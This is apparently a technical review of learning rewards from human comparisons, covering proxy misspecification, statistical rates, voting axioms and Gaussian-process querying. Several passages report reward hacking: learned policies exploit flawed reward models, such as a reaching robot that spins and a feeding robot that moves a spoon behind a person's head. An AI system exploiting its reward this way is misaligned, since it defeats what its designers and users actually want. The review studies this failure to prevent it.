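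The loss may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very bad. Their main theorem shows that the loss has no limit if moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The machine then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The typical case is diminishing returns. The first gains in the proxy may outweigh what the person gives up, but later gains are worth less and less, while what the person gives up matters more and more.

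In an invented example, a video site trades advertising revenue A against its users' well-being B, subject to A + B ≤ 4. The true utility is −exp(−A) − exp(−B), but the proxy reward is A alone.

| Revenue | Well-being | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −1.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.02 |
| 7 | −3 | 7 | −20.09 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, so someone who checked the results early would approve of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a site with four attributes (ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being) and a proxy that includes only two. True utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two the proxy includes.

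The theorem covers any continuous proxy that increases with each of its attributes, so a Gaussian process or neural network with the same inputs is no safer than a weighted sum. The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps optimising indefinitely and that the omitted attributes compete with the included ones. If better videos raise both revenue and well-being, with no trade-off between the two, leaving out well-being does little harm.

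Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to limit the damage. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, a correct reward for the remaining attributes is enough for it to do good. This is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Each step improves the person's situation if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. If the machine might waste resources, the person can only guarantee being no worse off, by switching the machine off immediately.

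### Detecting that a feature is missing

A person who cares about something outside the model will often seem irrational under every reward the model can express. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this to detect when the model may be missing something the person cares about. They use the consistency parameter β, which is close to zero for someone who seems to act at random. Most methods fix β in advance, but they estimate it together with the reward weights, fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 so that its scale can't be confused with β. If the estimate of β is low for every possible set of weights, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input.

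In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the method inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the method correctly reported low confidence in all the weights.

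Two other cases went less well. When people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, some of their movements also avoided the laptop. From those, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The robot made the opposite error when people tried to keep the cup near the table, which was one of its features. Most people lowered the cup gradually, while the formula favoured lowering it at once, so single demonstrations looked noisy. Pooling all 12 demonstrations recovered the correct weights.

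Bobu and colleagues then tested whether detection helps a robot that learns from physical corrections. Another 12 people pushed the arm to correct the cup's height above the table in two tasks and its tilt in two others. The robot's reward included the feature that needed correcting in only one task of each pair. A standard learner treated every push as evidence about the features it had. The new method reduced its updates when a push looked inefficient as a way of changing those features, but it couldn't teach the robot a missing feature. The new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the standard learner when the reward lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), and there was no significant difference when the reward included it. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task.

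The method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong choice rule, since both make people look inconsistent. It also becomes less sensitive as the reward model becomes more flexible, because some reward in a large class will explain almost any single input. The experiments used demonstrations and corrections, and a single comparison contains much less information. If a passenger prefers a speed of 0.7 to 0.5, a positive weight on speed explains the answer perfectly. The misfit appears only when the same passenger also prefers 0.7 to 0.9.

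### Pooling many people into one linear reward

Even if each person's reward is linear, the group's choices may not fit a single linear reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat the fitting of a reward model as an election. The annotators are voters and the chatbot's answers are candidates. Each voter ranks the answers by a linear reward, and the winning ranking must also come from a linear reward. They test two axioms:

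- Pareto optimality: if every voter ranks one answer above another, so does the result.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the result is that ranking.

Bradley-Terry fails both, as does every other method in a broad class that minimises a convex loss. The proof uses six answers, and the table below works through its construction with specific numbers. The weights on the two features are 1 and 3 for 70% of voters, and −1 and 0 for the other 30%. Every voter compares every pair of answers, and fitting Bradley-Terry to these comparisons gives weights of about 0.53 and 0.08.

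| Answer | Features | Reward for the 70% | Reward for the 30% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.14 |
| A′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.09 |
| B | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.61 |
| B′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.56 |
| C′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the voters prefer C′ to C, but the fitted reward puts C first. The larger group likes C′ for its second feature, and the smaller group likes it because it has less of the first. The pooled weights value the first feature and almost ignore the second, which is true of nobody in either group. The fit also fails majority consistency, since the larger group's ranking was available and agrees with the majority on every pair. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect weight vector in the original proof that can be corrected without affecting the theorem. The weights of 1 and 3 used here avoid the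 problem.)

Linearity causes only the failure of Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues note that with an unrestricted reward, Bradley-Terry reproduces the Borda count, a voting rule that satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. Making the reward only somewhat more flexible may not restore Pareto optimality, though. Nasipuri and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) with showing that polynomial rewards of limited degree still fail both axioms. They add that Pareto optimality returns if the comparisons cover all directions evenly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes Hollender and Kraiczy's work more favourably, as showing that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can enforce both axioms.

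Ge and colleagues first try a loss that depends only on which answer the majority prefers in each pair. It satisfies majority consistency but fails Pareto optimality, and they prove that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences also fails Pareto optimality. They then propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. This rule gives each answer a Copeland score, which is the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the highest score that some linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. In the example, it returns the larger group's ranking.

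The remedy satisfies both axioms, and a series of linear programs can compute it efficiently. It requires the majority's preference and any unanimous preference for each pair, which are hard to determine when annotators compare only a few answers each. It also assumes that every voter's ranking is linear in the features. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods.

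Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about voters. They let each answer's reward differ from the linear formula by its own adjustment, then look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms as far as majority cycles allow. The total measures how poorly the features fit the group's preferences. Answers nobody has judged have no adjustments, so only the linear part can score them. A second version therefore also penalises errors in the linear part. On one dataset of human preferences, that version's linear part violated the axioms about 16% less often than linear Bradley-Terry.

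### The case for linear rewards

A linear reward can still lead to good choices when it is only approximately right. Suppose it differs from the true reward by at most e on every available option. Then the option it ranks highest has a true reward within 2e of the best, because the linear reward can be at most e too high for that option and at most e too low for the best one. For the passenger who prefers a speed of 0.7, a straight line can match the true reward to within h²/8 over a range of speeds of width h. This error is 0.125 for the full range, but only 0.005 for a range of width 0.2. A car that chooses only within the narrow range would therefore lose at most 0.01 in true reward by using the line fitted to that range.

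This defence holds only if the features keep the error small for every option that the search can reach, and good average accuracy on the comparisons doesn't show that they do. A designer who knows that passengers dislike both very slow and very fast driving can include v² from the start. One who doesn't can still inspect the fitted reward. A single positive weight on speed means that faster is always better, and a passenger could reject that claim without riding in the car. A neural network trained on the same comparisons might make the same mistake above 0.7, but no single weight would reveal it, so somebody would have to test the network at those speeds to find out.

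## How many comparisons does a flexible reward model need, and does a good fit mean it is right?

A neural network can represent a passenger's preference for a speed of 0.7 even if nobody added speed squared as a feature. The comparisons must then determine the shape of the reward as well as its weights. The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the number of features and how abruptly the reward can change.

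### Why the cost grows with the number of features

If we know only that options with similar features have similar rewards, we have to estimate an option's reward from comparisons that involve nearby options. With a single feature that runs from 0 to 1, ten neighbourhoods of width 0.1 cover every option. With ten such features, we need 10 billion neighbourhoods of that width, and nearly all of them contain no data. Wider neighbourhoods contain more data, but averaging over them hides real differences in reward.

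The amount of blur depends on the reward's smoothness, β. With β = 1, there is a limit on how fast the reward changes as the features change. With β = 2, there is also a limit on how fast its slope changes, and so on for larger values. If the neighbourhoods have width h, a suitable method blurs the reward by about h^β. Each neighbourhood contains about N × h^d of the N comparisons, where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants:

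squared error ≈ h^(2β) + 1/(N h^d)

Narrower neighbourhoods reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are about equal, which gives:

squared error ≈ N^(−2β/(2β + d))

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method achieves a better exponent for every function of a given smoothness, so statisticians call this the minimax rate. For a correct linear model, the squared error is proportional to 1/N, so halving it takes twice as many comparisons, however many features there are. The table compares the linear model's rate with Stone's and with an upper bound that Luo and colleagues proved in 2025 for neural network reward models. Their bound on the squared error is of order N^(−β/(2β + d)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

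| Features (d) | Smoothness (β) | Correct linear model | Stone's rate | 2025 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 times the data | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 4 | 2 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 10 | 2 | 2 times | 11 times | 128 times |
| 20 | 2 | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The exponent in the 2025 bound is half of Stone's, which squares the factor. The difference comes from the proof, not from the use of neural networks. Luo and colleagues start from the inequality quoted earlier for approximation and estimation error, which uses the largest gap between L and L̂ in the model class. That gap shrinks only with the square root of N. But it may belong to a function far from the truth, which fitting would rule out given a reasonable amount of data. A sharper analysis is restricted to functions close to the truth. The square root then disappears because chance has much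 less effect on how those functions compare with one another.

The approximation term is loose in a similar way. The proof assumes that if the network's best reward is off by a small amount e, the log-likelihood falls by an amount proportional to e. Near its maximum the log-likelihood is almost flat, so the fall scales more like e².

Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, closed this gap for a closely related model. They give each item its own score, such as a tennis player's ability, and add a neural network function of the item's features, such as the player's age. The squared error in the network part shrinks at a rate with Stone's exponent, apart from logarithms and a term of order n/N for estimating the scores of n items. Sun and colleagues also obtain Stone's exponent for networks on embeddings, under their most favourable regularity condition,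 though they measure the error in the predicted choice probabilities.

So 11 is the better guide for ten features, though it describes the hardest reward of the given smoothness. It also describes only how fast the error falls, not how large it starts. For the 768-number embedding of the smallest GPT-2, Stone's rate with β = 2 implies that halving the squared error takes about 10^58 times as much data. Since developers do fit useful reward models to embeddings, the rewards they learn must be far easier to learn than the worst case.

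### What makes a reward easier to learn

The options may not fill the space of features. If speed and lane position determine all ten features of a car's trajectory, the trajectories lie on a two-dimensional surface. A method that adapts to this surface faces a two-dimensional problem, and Stone's factor falls from 11 to 2.8. Christiano, Leike and colleagues remark in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the behaviour they wanted from simulated robots occupied a low-dimensional part of a much larger space. However, the data provide almost no information about options off the surface, and a search for high rewards may find such options.

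Clear preferences help in a different way. Luo and colleagues measure a reward model by its regret, the true reward lost by choosing the option it ranks highest. If the best option leads by a wide margin, moderate errors in the reward don't change which option comes first. Their margin condition makes this precise for prompts and answers. It limits the share of prompts on which the best answer would beat some rival with a probability of at most 1/2 + t:

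share of prompts ≤ c × t^(α/(1 − α))

Here c is a constant, and α runs from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (the best answer always wins clearly). With α = 0.75, the exponent is 3, so halving t cuts the permitted share of close calls to an eighth. Luo and colleagues then prove that regret is at most of order:

(squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α))

Without the condition, the regret bound scales with the cube root of the squared error, so halving the bound requires an eightfold reduction in squared error. With α = 0.75, the required reduction is 2.8-fold, and it approaches twofold as α approaches 1. At Stone's rate for d = 10 and β = 2, halving the regret bound takes about 1,450 times as many comparisons without the condition, 38 times as many with α = 0.75, and 11 times as many as α approaches 1.

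The condition leaves the error in the reward itself unchanged. Large reward differences even make the reward harder to measure, as in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. Clear preferences are therefore more useful for finding the best answer than for getting accurate scores.

Luo and colleagues tested the idea on 16,384 simulated comparisons, with ten features and a reward made of sine waves. When they replaced the choice probabilities in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%, regret rose with the share replaced. In a separate test, regret fell and then rose as they made the network larger, as expected from the two kinds of error, but a wide range of sizes did almost equally well. An engineer therefore doesn't need to know β in advance to choose a reasonable network size.

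### A case where flexibility is nearly free

Arbitrary smooth functions of many features need the large number of comparisons described above, but other kinds of flexibility can need far fewer. Bradley-Terry, for example, gives each item one score, which forces the log-odds to add up. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 69% of the time.

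*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) drops the scores and assumes only a form of stochastic transitivity. In its strong form, the items have an order, and a higher item beats any third item at least as often as a lower one does. In the example, people could prefer A to C anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time. Bradley-Terry and probit are special cases, and the paper gives examples from the wider class that both of these models fit badly.

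Shah and colleagues prove that the probabilities in the wider class can be estimated at the same rate as under the parametric models, up to logarithmic factors, even though a thousand items have 499,500 pairs. This is possible because, once we know the order of the items, the probabilities can only change in one direction along each row and column of the table, so each entry restricts its neighbours. Specifying the order of a thousand items takes only about 8.5 bits per item.

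The difficulty is in the computation instead. Fitting Bradley-Terry is a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly, whereas the obvious way to find the best transitive table is to search through all 1000! orders. Shah and colleagues study faster alternatives, some of which reach the best rate for narrower classes.

This result loosens the choice rule but not the shape of a reward over features, so it gives no way to score an option that nobody has compared, and it still rules out cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) allows cycles by assuming instead that the table of probabilities has approximately low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns nearly reproduce it.

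### How many comparisons people actually gave

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a neural network reward model could learn from a few hundred or a few thousand human comparisons. Their system trains the reward model and the policy together. The policy acts in a simulation, and the system selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip in each pair. The system updates the reward model on these choices, trains the policy on the new reward, and repeats the process with clips of the policy's latest behaviour.

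| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, with mixed final scores |
| A hopping robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A running robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
| Staying level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of each episode |

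The true rewards in the robot tasks were at most quadratic in the features, so a structured model with the right terms could have represented them too. Each robot task had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the eight tasks. The games were harder, and in Q*bert the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level.

The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of human effort. Christiano and colleagues report using about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, whose earlier method assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features, but less than 10 times as much human time. Each comparison was faster because people judged a pair of short clips, which took three to five seconds, instead of whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage,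 compared with about $25 for computing.

Later work tried to reduce this effort further without restricting the reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations. Their system beat an imitation learner in seven of nine games and outperformed humans in two, but they also found policies that exploited errors in the reward model.

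*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) aims to avoid wasting questions at the start of training, when a robot moves at random and people have little to judge. The robot first explores without human input, earning an internal reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips people see show varied and coherent movement. PEBBLE also recalculates the reward of all past experience whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from that experience. It outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and object manipulation. The same basic method has since become standard for chatbots, where a pretrained network supplies much of what the reward model would otherwise have to learn from comparisons.

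These numbers are hard to reconcile with a claim in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of their Gaussian process paper, that neural network reward models "typically need tens of thousands of preference queries". The paper cites the work of Christiano and colleagues as one of three examples, but that work used at most 5,500 comparisons, and 700 for the robot tasks.

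The claim is easier to defend if the reward model must be accurate for every trajectory. Christiano and colleagues measured only the final policy's performance, which can be good even if the reward model is accurate only for the behaviour the policy passes through. Bıyık and colleagues also argue that a network has too many parameters for active querying to help much. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 results partly support this. On some tasks, choosing the pairs on which the predictions of three reward networks differed most worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

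### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A network with enough data to predict new comparisons well may still be a bad reward to optimise. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They produced trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert policy, and used the true reward to answer every comparison without error. After fitting the reward model, they checked it on 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories and then trained a policy on it for a million steps.

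| Task | Training comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

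Poor policy training can't explain these failures. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward for reaching gave the failed policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4, while their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. The failed policy had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly, which Tien and colleagues call reward misidentification.

The reaching robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. Angular speed is not part of the true reward, but it was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the model gave it a small positive effect. Like the wrong distance weight in the earlier car example, this error had little effect on predictions within the data, but it added a lot to the predicted reward once the policy spun much faster than the robot had in training.

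*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates the problem to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can do well in training by learning to run to the right, and the mistake appears only when the coin is somewhere else.

Irrelevant features make such accidents more likely. As Tien and colleagues removed them from the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. But removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was a relevant one. The robot nearly always approached the person's mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth. The trained policy then carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

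### Why more data of the same kind may not help

A simplified version of the feeding task shows how the accuracy can be so high. Let y be the spoon's position, from −1 in front of the face, through 0 at the mouth, to 1 behind the head. The true reward is −|y|, but the model has learned y. The two are equal in front of the face. Suppose 98% of positions in the data are in front and 2% behind, spread evenly on each side. The model correctly predicts every comparison between two positions in front, half of those between a front and a back position, and none between two at the back. Its overall accuracy is 98%, but it assigns the highest reward to y = 1, where the true reward is at its minimum.

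Unlike a linear reward in y, a network's reward can start to fall at the mouth. About 4% of the comparisons here involve a position behind the head, so the network could learn this from a large enough dataset. If the data contain no such positions, every reward that equals y in front of the face fits equally well, regardless of its values behind the head. A million more comparisons from in front would not distinguish between these rewards. Which one the network learns then depends on its design and training, not on the person's preferences.

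The rates at the start of this section don't rule out this outcome because, like the linear guarantee, they cover only the average error on the data. If a policy visits some region 1,000 times as often as that region appears in the data, the reward model's average squared error can be 1,000 times as large under the policy as on the data.

The number of comparisons can also overstate how much a dataset covers. Tien and colleagues obtained their 52,326 comparisons by pairing just 324 trajectories, and the 780 by pairing 40. The larger set raised success at feeding from about 6% to 60%. It barely helped with scratching, and for reaching, the policy's true reward was lower with 52,326 comparisons (−42.7) than with 7,140 (−11.9).

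A more flexible reward model can fit the training data better and still be less accurate on the states that a trained policy visits. Tien and colleagues compared two sizes of reward network by their distance from the true reward. The larger network was closer on the training data (0.21 against 0.23) but further away on the states that the trained policies visited (0.71 against 0.60).

Errors in the answers had a similar effect. When a simulated user mislabelled about 3% of the pairs, the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policy did much worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%, so choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy may lead to a bad policy.

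The learned reward didn't fail in every task. For a simulated running robot, it roughly agreed with the true reward when trained on 7,140 or more comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a feature the network received directly. In the scratching task, by contrast, the network had all the low-level information it needed about position and force, but it didn't learn to identify a scratching motion from it, even with tens of thousands of comparisons, a larger network and no irrelevant features. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added a single feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

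When nobody can supply the right feature, the alternative is to collect comparisons of the behavior the policy produces. Tien and colleagues first tried to keep the policy near the training data by penalizing it for leaving, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty too and performed even worse. Christiano and colleagues instead asked for new comparisons throughout training. If a policy starts to spin, a person sees clips of the spinning and can reject them.

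When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policies sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues and Tien and colleagues both also used a version of the reaching task. The first team came close to the performance of the true reward with 700 human comparisons collected during training, while the second reached a 10% success rate with 52,326 error-free comparisons collected beforehand. The two versions had different rewards and training methods, so this isn't a controlled test, but it suggests that the source of the comparisons can matter more than their number.

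## Can a Gaussian process be both flexible and economical with data?

A Gaussian process can represent a curved reward and estimate how uncertain that reward is at every option. A program can use this uncertainty to ask only the questions whose answers would reduce it most. Bıyık and colleagues' method, which works this way, learned nonlinear rewards from up to 200 answers in simulation and from 15 answers in a study with people. When the true reward was linear and there were ten features, the method still performed worse than a linear model after 200 answers.

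### From similarity to reward

The method starts with the radial basis function kernel, which gives the correlation between two options' rewards before anyone has answered a question:

k(x, y) = exp(−θ ‖x − y‖²)

Here x and y are the two options' feature values, ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them, and θ sets how quickly the correlation fades. The passenger in the earlier example compares speeds between 0 and 1 and likes 0.7 best. With θ = 10, the rewards of two speeds 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.90, which falls to 0.41 at a distance of 0.3 and to 0.08 at 0.5. The kernel therefore assumes that the reward is smooth, but not that it rises, falls or has a single peak.

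To fix the constant that comparisons can't determine, Bıyık and colleagues set the reward to zero at one arbitrary point x̄ by subtracting a second term from the kernel:

exp(−θ ‖x − x̄‖² − θ ‖y − x̄‖²)

When x = x̄, the two terms cancel, so there is no uncertainty about the reward at that point. The model can still represent any preference, but the choice of x̄ has some effect when there are few answers. Before any answers, the reward difference between two distant options has a variance of 2, or 1 if one of them is x̄.

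### What one answer changes

After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the Gaussian distribution over rewards by the probit probability of that answer. The product is no longer Gaussian and has no convenient formula, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable rewards and fits a Gaussian centered on them with the same curvature at that point. Expectation propagation, an alternative, is more accurate but slower.

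Suppose the passenger compares speeds of 0.7 and 1 and picks 0.7. With θ = 10, σ = 0.5 and the reward fixed at zero for a speed of 0, the approximation gives these estimates:

| Speed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 0 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.30 |

The estimates peak at a speed of about 0.6. A linear reward fitted to the same answer would have a negative weight on speed, so it would recommend a speed of 0. The Gaussian process avoids this extreme because an answer's effect fades with distance, and the estimates return towards zero. The peak is so close to 0.7 partly by luck, since a passenger whose favourite speed was 0.4 would have given the same answer and produced the same estimates.

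The answer also reduces the uncertainty. The standard deviation of the reward difference between the two speeds falls from 1.09 to 0.77.

### Choosing the next comparison

Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by information gain, as in their earlier work on linear rewards. With a linear reward, one sampled weight vector gives the reward of every option. A Gaussian process has no such vector, so a program would need to sample rewards many times for every trajectory it considers. They replace the sampling with a formula. Let Δ be the expected difference in reward between the two options, g the variance of that difference, and h(p) the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. The two entropy terms are:

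H(answer) = h( Φ( Δ / √(2σ² + g) ) )

average H(answer given the reward) ≈ √( c / (c + 2g) ) × exp( −Δ² / (c + 2g) )

The information gain is the first term minus the second. The second is approximate because it replaces the entropy curve with a bell curve, and the value of c that matches the probit model is 2π ln(2) σ². (The published formula has half this value, apparently because a factor of √2 went missing. With the smaller c, a question can score well above zero even when the reward difference is already certain.)

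When an option is compared with itself, Δ is zero. The variance g is also zero, because it is the sum of the two rewards' variances minus twice their covariance. The first term is then h(½) = 1 and the second is also 1, so the question scores 0 under either value of c. Information gain can't be negative, so no question can score lower. The table compares this question with some others for the passenger.

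| Question | First term | Second term | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 against 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 against 0.75 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 against 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 against 1, after the passenger has picked 0.7 once | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.27 |

We can't predict the answer to any of the first three questions. The third is more useful than the second because speeds of 0.7 and 1 may well have very different rewards, and if they do, the passenger can answer reliably. Repeating the question still gives some information, since the first answer may have been a mistake.

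### Three simulated tasks

Bıyık and colleagues compared three learners: a Gaussian process with chosen questions, a Gaussian process with random questions, and a linear reward with chosen questions. They simulated the answers from linear and quadratic true rewards with random coefficients, and ran each comparison five times with up to 200 questions.

| Task | Features | Weights in a quadratic reward | Result when the true reward was linear |
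|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: a car that another car cuts off | 4 | 14 | The linear model learned faster, and the Gaussian process caught up |
| Tosser: a robot that hits a falling capsule into a basket | 2 | 5 | The linear model learned faster, and the Gaussian process caught up |
| Swimmer: a three-link swimming robot | 10 | 65 | The Gaussian process was still behind after 200 questions, though improving |

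When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than the linear model in all three tasks. The linear model's accuracy varied widely between runs, depending on how well a linear function fit the reward. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated human–robot system with a nonlinear true reward. With chosen questions, the Gaussian process kept improving, while the linear model levelled off with a preference error above 10%.

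These comparisons leave out an obvious rival, a linear reward with squares and pairwise products as extra features, which can represent every quadratic reward exactly. In Driver it would have only 14 weights, which 200 answers could probably determine well. The results show that a Gaussian process can beat a model of the wrong form, but not that it beats a modest extension of that model. However, a designer who chooses the extension has to know that quadratic terms are enough, which isn't necessary with a Gaussian process.

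Chosen questions also beat random ones in all three tasks, though the size of the advantage depends on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, in which the car shuffles back and forth or the robot misses the capsule. Bıyık and colleagues wanted an accurate reward everywhere, so they tested instead on trajectories spread evenly over the features. They note that a test set with too many trajectories would again consist mostly of dull ones, and random questions could then look as good or better.

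They suggest tracking the probability that the reward is linear and choosing questions partly to find out whether it is. This could recover some of the linear model's speed in tasks like Swimmer, but they leave the idea to future work.

### The mini-golf study

Bıyık and colleagues tested the three methods with people, using their mini-golf robot. Ten participants each gave each of the eight targets a different score from 2 to 9. The robot was given neither the scores nor the targets' locations, and it learned a reward over only two features, the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order, 15 from each method and 5 random ones for testing. The robot then played the best shot under each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

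| Method | Accuracy on test questions (± standard error) | Rating of the final shot (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions did significantly better than each alternative on both measures (p < 0.05). But each person answered only five test questions, for a total of 50, so accuracies of 0.74 and 0.62 correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions. If we treat the 50 answers as independent, 37 correct predictions are compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 84%. We can therefore be more confident that the method outperformed the alternatives than about the size of its advantage.

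The linear reward was also bound to struggle on this task because it can't rank a target in the middle as the best. It occasionally earned high ratings when a person's favourite target was near the edge. Adding the squares of speed and angle, and their product, would have given it five weights and allowed a peak anywhere in the range, although it still couldn't have reproduced eight unrelated scores. The rating of 3.4 reflects badly chosen features, and a designer who knew about the targets would have chosen others.

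The results with random questions help separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of choosing the questions. With 15 random questions, the Gaussian process predicted no better than the linear reward with 15 chosen ones, so flexibility alone did not improve accuracy. Choosing the questions raised the Gaussian process's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74. Both flexibility and question choice seem to have mattered in the ratings, where the Gaussian process with random questions scored 1.7 points above the linear reward and choosing the questions added another 1.8. Without a linear reward trained on random questions, we can't tell whether good questions help a flexible model more than a rigid one.

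### Computation

The method saves human effort but needs a lot of computation. After N comparisons it works with a matrix of 2N rows and columns, and inverting it the standard way takes about eight times as long when N doubles. Choosing a question is also slow, because the program must score every pair from a pool of 1,000 trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues report an average of 82 to 84 seconds per question, or about four and a half hours for 200 questions. They found that experiments with more than 200 questions needed too much computation to run.

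Most of this work is unnecessary when the aim is only to find the best option, as it often is. Someone who wants a comfortable exoskeleton gait doesn't need to know which of two uncomfortable gaits is worse. Ideally, a program would choose the questions that give the most information about which trajectory is best, but calculating this takes too much computation. Bıyık and colleagues fix one option in every question as the trajectory with the highest estimated reward, and choose only the other by information gain. This cuts the time per question to 0.12 seconds.

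They tested this variant in 50 runs per task, measuring the true reward lost by picking the trajectory that looked best. In Driver, the variant did best until the full method overtook it, perhaps because the variant sometimes neglected a region that contained the best trajectory. The variant stayed ahead for all 200 questions in Swimmer, and the two performed about equally well in Tosser. A faster method, Thompson sampling, compares the last winner with the best trajectory under one randomly sampled reward. It took a few milliseconds per question but ended up worse in Driver and Swimmer, possibly because it often compared options with similar rewards. In all these runs, the true reward came from the same Gaussian process that the methods assumed, so the runs don't test what happens when the kernel is wrong.

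### The kernel is also structure

Someone still has to choose the features for a Gaussian process, since Bıyık and colleagues consider it unrealistic to use the whole trajectory as input. Their Swimmer experiment, which used averages of the robot's raw states and actions, suggests why. With θ = 10, two options that differ by 0.3 in one feature have a correlation of 0.41. If they differ by 0.3 in all ten features, the correlation is about 0.0001, so an answer about one provides almost no information about the other. With a smaller θ, each answer would provide information about more distant options, but the model would also smooth over real differences.

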